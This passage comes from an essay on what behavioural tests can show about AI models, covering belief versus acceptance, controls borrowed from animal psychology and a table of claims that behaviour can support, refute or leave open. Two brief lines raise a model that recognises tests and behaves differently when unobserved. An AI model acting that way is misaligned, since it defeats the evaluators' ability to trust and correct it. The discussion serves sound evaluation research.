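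The fish are a good example of why a scientist should watch behaviour before looking inside, but they give little reason to study behaviour alone. The scientists eventually discovered a filter in the fish's nervous system, and watching the fish hunt had only helped them work out where to look for it.

Behaviour alone may also fail to distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose a model tells a curious user that a bridge is safe, but won't say so to someone about to drive a heavy lorry over it. Perhaps it only accepted the claim and stopped when the stakes rose, or perhaps it was 95% confident throughout but requires 99% before it advises a lorry driver. Both explanations fit the same answers. A tester could offer the model bets at various odds, but she would have to assume something about what the model wants. A probe could help if researchers had one they trusted as a measure of confidence.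 If its reading stayed the same in both conversations, that would suggest the model's belief was steady and its standard for acting on it was stricter with the driver.

Friedman and Duede's argument therefore shows that internal evidence is not enough by itself. It doesn't show that behaviour is enough, and they don't quite claim that it is. They say that research on models' internals is still worth pursuing, though they expect it to provide the smaller part of the explanation.

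They make a stronger case that many practical questions can be answered without deciding whether a model has beliefs. In one study they describe, researchers asked language models for their views on matters such as banning single-use plastics, and checked whether the models chose disposable or reusable cutlery. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated the subject or read about it. This matters to anyone who plans to use a model in long conversations, whether or not the model believes anything.

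But they also accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, which is where knowing the mechanism helps most. Someone who had found that the taxi network stored sequences of turns rather than streets could have predicted without testing that detours would make it fail.

### How tests go wrong

Friedman and Duede recommend "severe" tests, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test of a hypothesis is severe if a system would almost certainly fail it if the hypothesis were false. Animal psychologists have had to work out how to design such tests because their subjects can't explain what they are doing. Some of the controls these psychologists use transfer well to AI.

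A system may already have seen the answers to a test. A pigeon that has seen the same pictures hundreds of times may have memorised which to peck, so experimenters switch to new pictures and count the first response to each, before any reward can teach the bird. For AI models, the equivalent is a problem that was written after training ended or never published. Warrier and colleagues keep some of AutumnBench's problems private for this reason. This control is harder to apply to language models because testers rarely know everything in a model's training data, whereas a laboratory can know everything it has shown a pigeon. Testers can also change a familiar puzzle so that the well-known answer becomes wrong.

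A task may also contain cues that reveal the answer. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions without knowing the answers, Hans could no longer answer correctly, because he had been stopping when he saw the questioner relax. The general language models that seemed to rival Centaur at predicting people's choices also relied on a cue, the rewards listed in their instructions.

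Researchers can control for a suspected cue by removing it or by making it point to the wrong answer. The sentence about the keys makes the cue misleading, because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) removed a cue in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, which tested whether models could anticipate an opponent in rock-paper-scissors. Language models have biases about those three words, so the researchers renamed the choices J, Q and Z and kept the rules.

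With this control in place, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents that reasoned to different depths, and did better than the human participants. Sohail and colleagues inferred the players' strategies from their choices alone, by checking which of several mathematical models of strategic reasoning best predicted those choices. This is a good way to form a hypothesis about the process behind behaviour, but it can't rule out a strategy that the researchers didn't include.

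Finally, a system may have an ability but fail a test because of how the test presents the problem. Elephants had done badly when experimenters gave them sticks to reach food, but an elephant holds a stick in its trunk, which it also needs to smell and feel for the food. In 2011 Preston Foerder and colleagues gave an elephant called Kandula a large plastic cube instead. He rolled the cube under food that hung out of reach and stood on it.

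An easy task in the same format is a good check on whether a model can handle that format. If a model that received an AutumnBench grid as lists of colours couldn't locate the yellow square, its failure to predict the next scene would be poor evidence about whether it had learned the rules. Presenting the same problem in several ways also helps. Warrier and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt affected models' scores, and they recommend reporting results for several wordings.

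None of these controls deals with a model that recognises the test and behaves differently because of it.

### What behaviour can support, refute and leave open

How much behaviour can settle depends on the claim. The table applies this to claims of the sort that people make about AI systems.

| Claim | What behaviour can do |
|---|---|
| It can find a new route after a detour. | Support it, through success after many unpredictable detours |
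| Its policy carries information about how its environment works. | Support it, through success at many different goals |
| It always gives legal directions. | Refute it, with a single illegal turn |
| It applies Newton's law to any question about orbits. | Refute it, with wrong answers on a fair test |
| It only repeats answers from its training data. | Refute it, with correct answers to new problems |
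| It cannot learn a rule by exploring. | Refute it, with one well-controlled success |
| It codes Othello discs as mine and yours, not as black and white. | Leave it open |
| It consults a stored map, and does not rely on many separate rules. | Leave it open, though failures in odd places favour separate rules |
| It believes what it says, and does not merely accept it. | Leave it open without assumptions about what it wants |
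| It will behave the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. | Leave it open if it can recognise the tests |

Success is usually more informative than failure about what a system *can* do. One elephant that used a cube to solve a problem refuted the idea that elephants can't solve such problems, while the earlier failures with sticks had shown little. An AI model's failure on a benchmark shows that it won't reliably do the task in that form, which may be all a prospective user needs to know. People often treat such a failure as proof that the model lacks an ability, but it is evidence of that only after the tester has varied the format and the model has passed easier versions.

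A failure is more informative than a success when the claim is about what a system *always* does. A thousand legal routes can't prove that a network always gives legal routes, but one route down a street that doesn't exist is enough to disprove it.

The claim about mine and yours is the clearest example of one that behaviour cannot settle. Two networks, one with each coding, could predict exactly the same moves in every game, so their play would not distinguish them. Most users have no reason to care which coding a network has, but it matters to someone who wants to change how the network represents the board, because she has to know which activations to alter and in which direction.

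"It has a world model" could go in several rows of the table, depending on what it means. If it means that the taxi network's policy carries information about Manhattan, behaviour supports it, since the network could hardly find so many new routes otherwise. If it means that the network has the complete street map, behaviour refutes it. If it means that the network plans each route by consulting an internal map, even a patchy one, the routes alone don't show whether it is true. To test that, researchers would have to find the map, alter a street in it and see whether the directions change.
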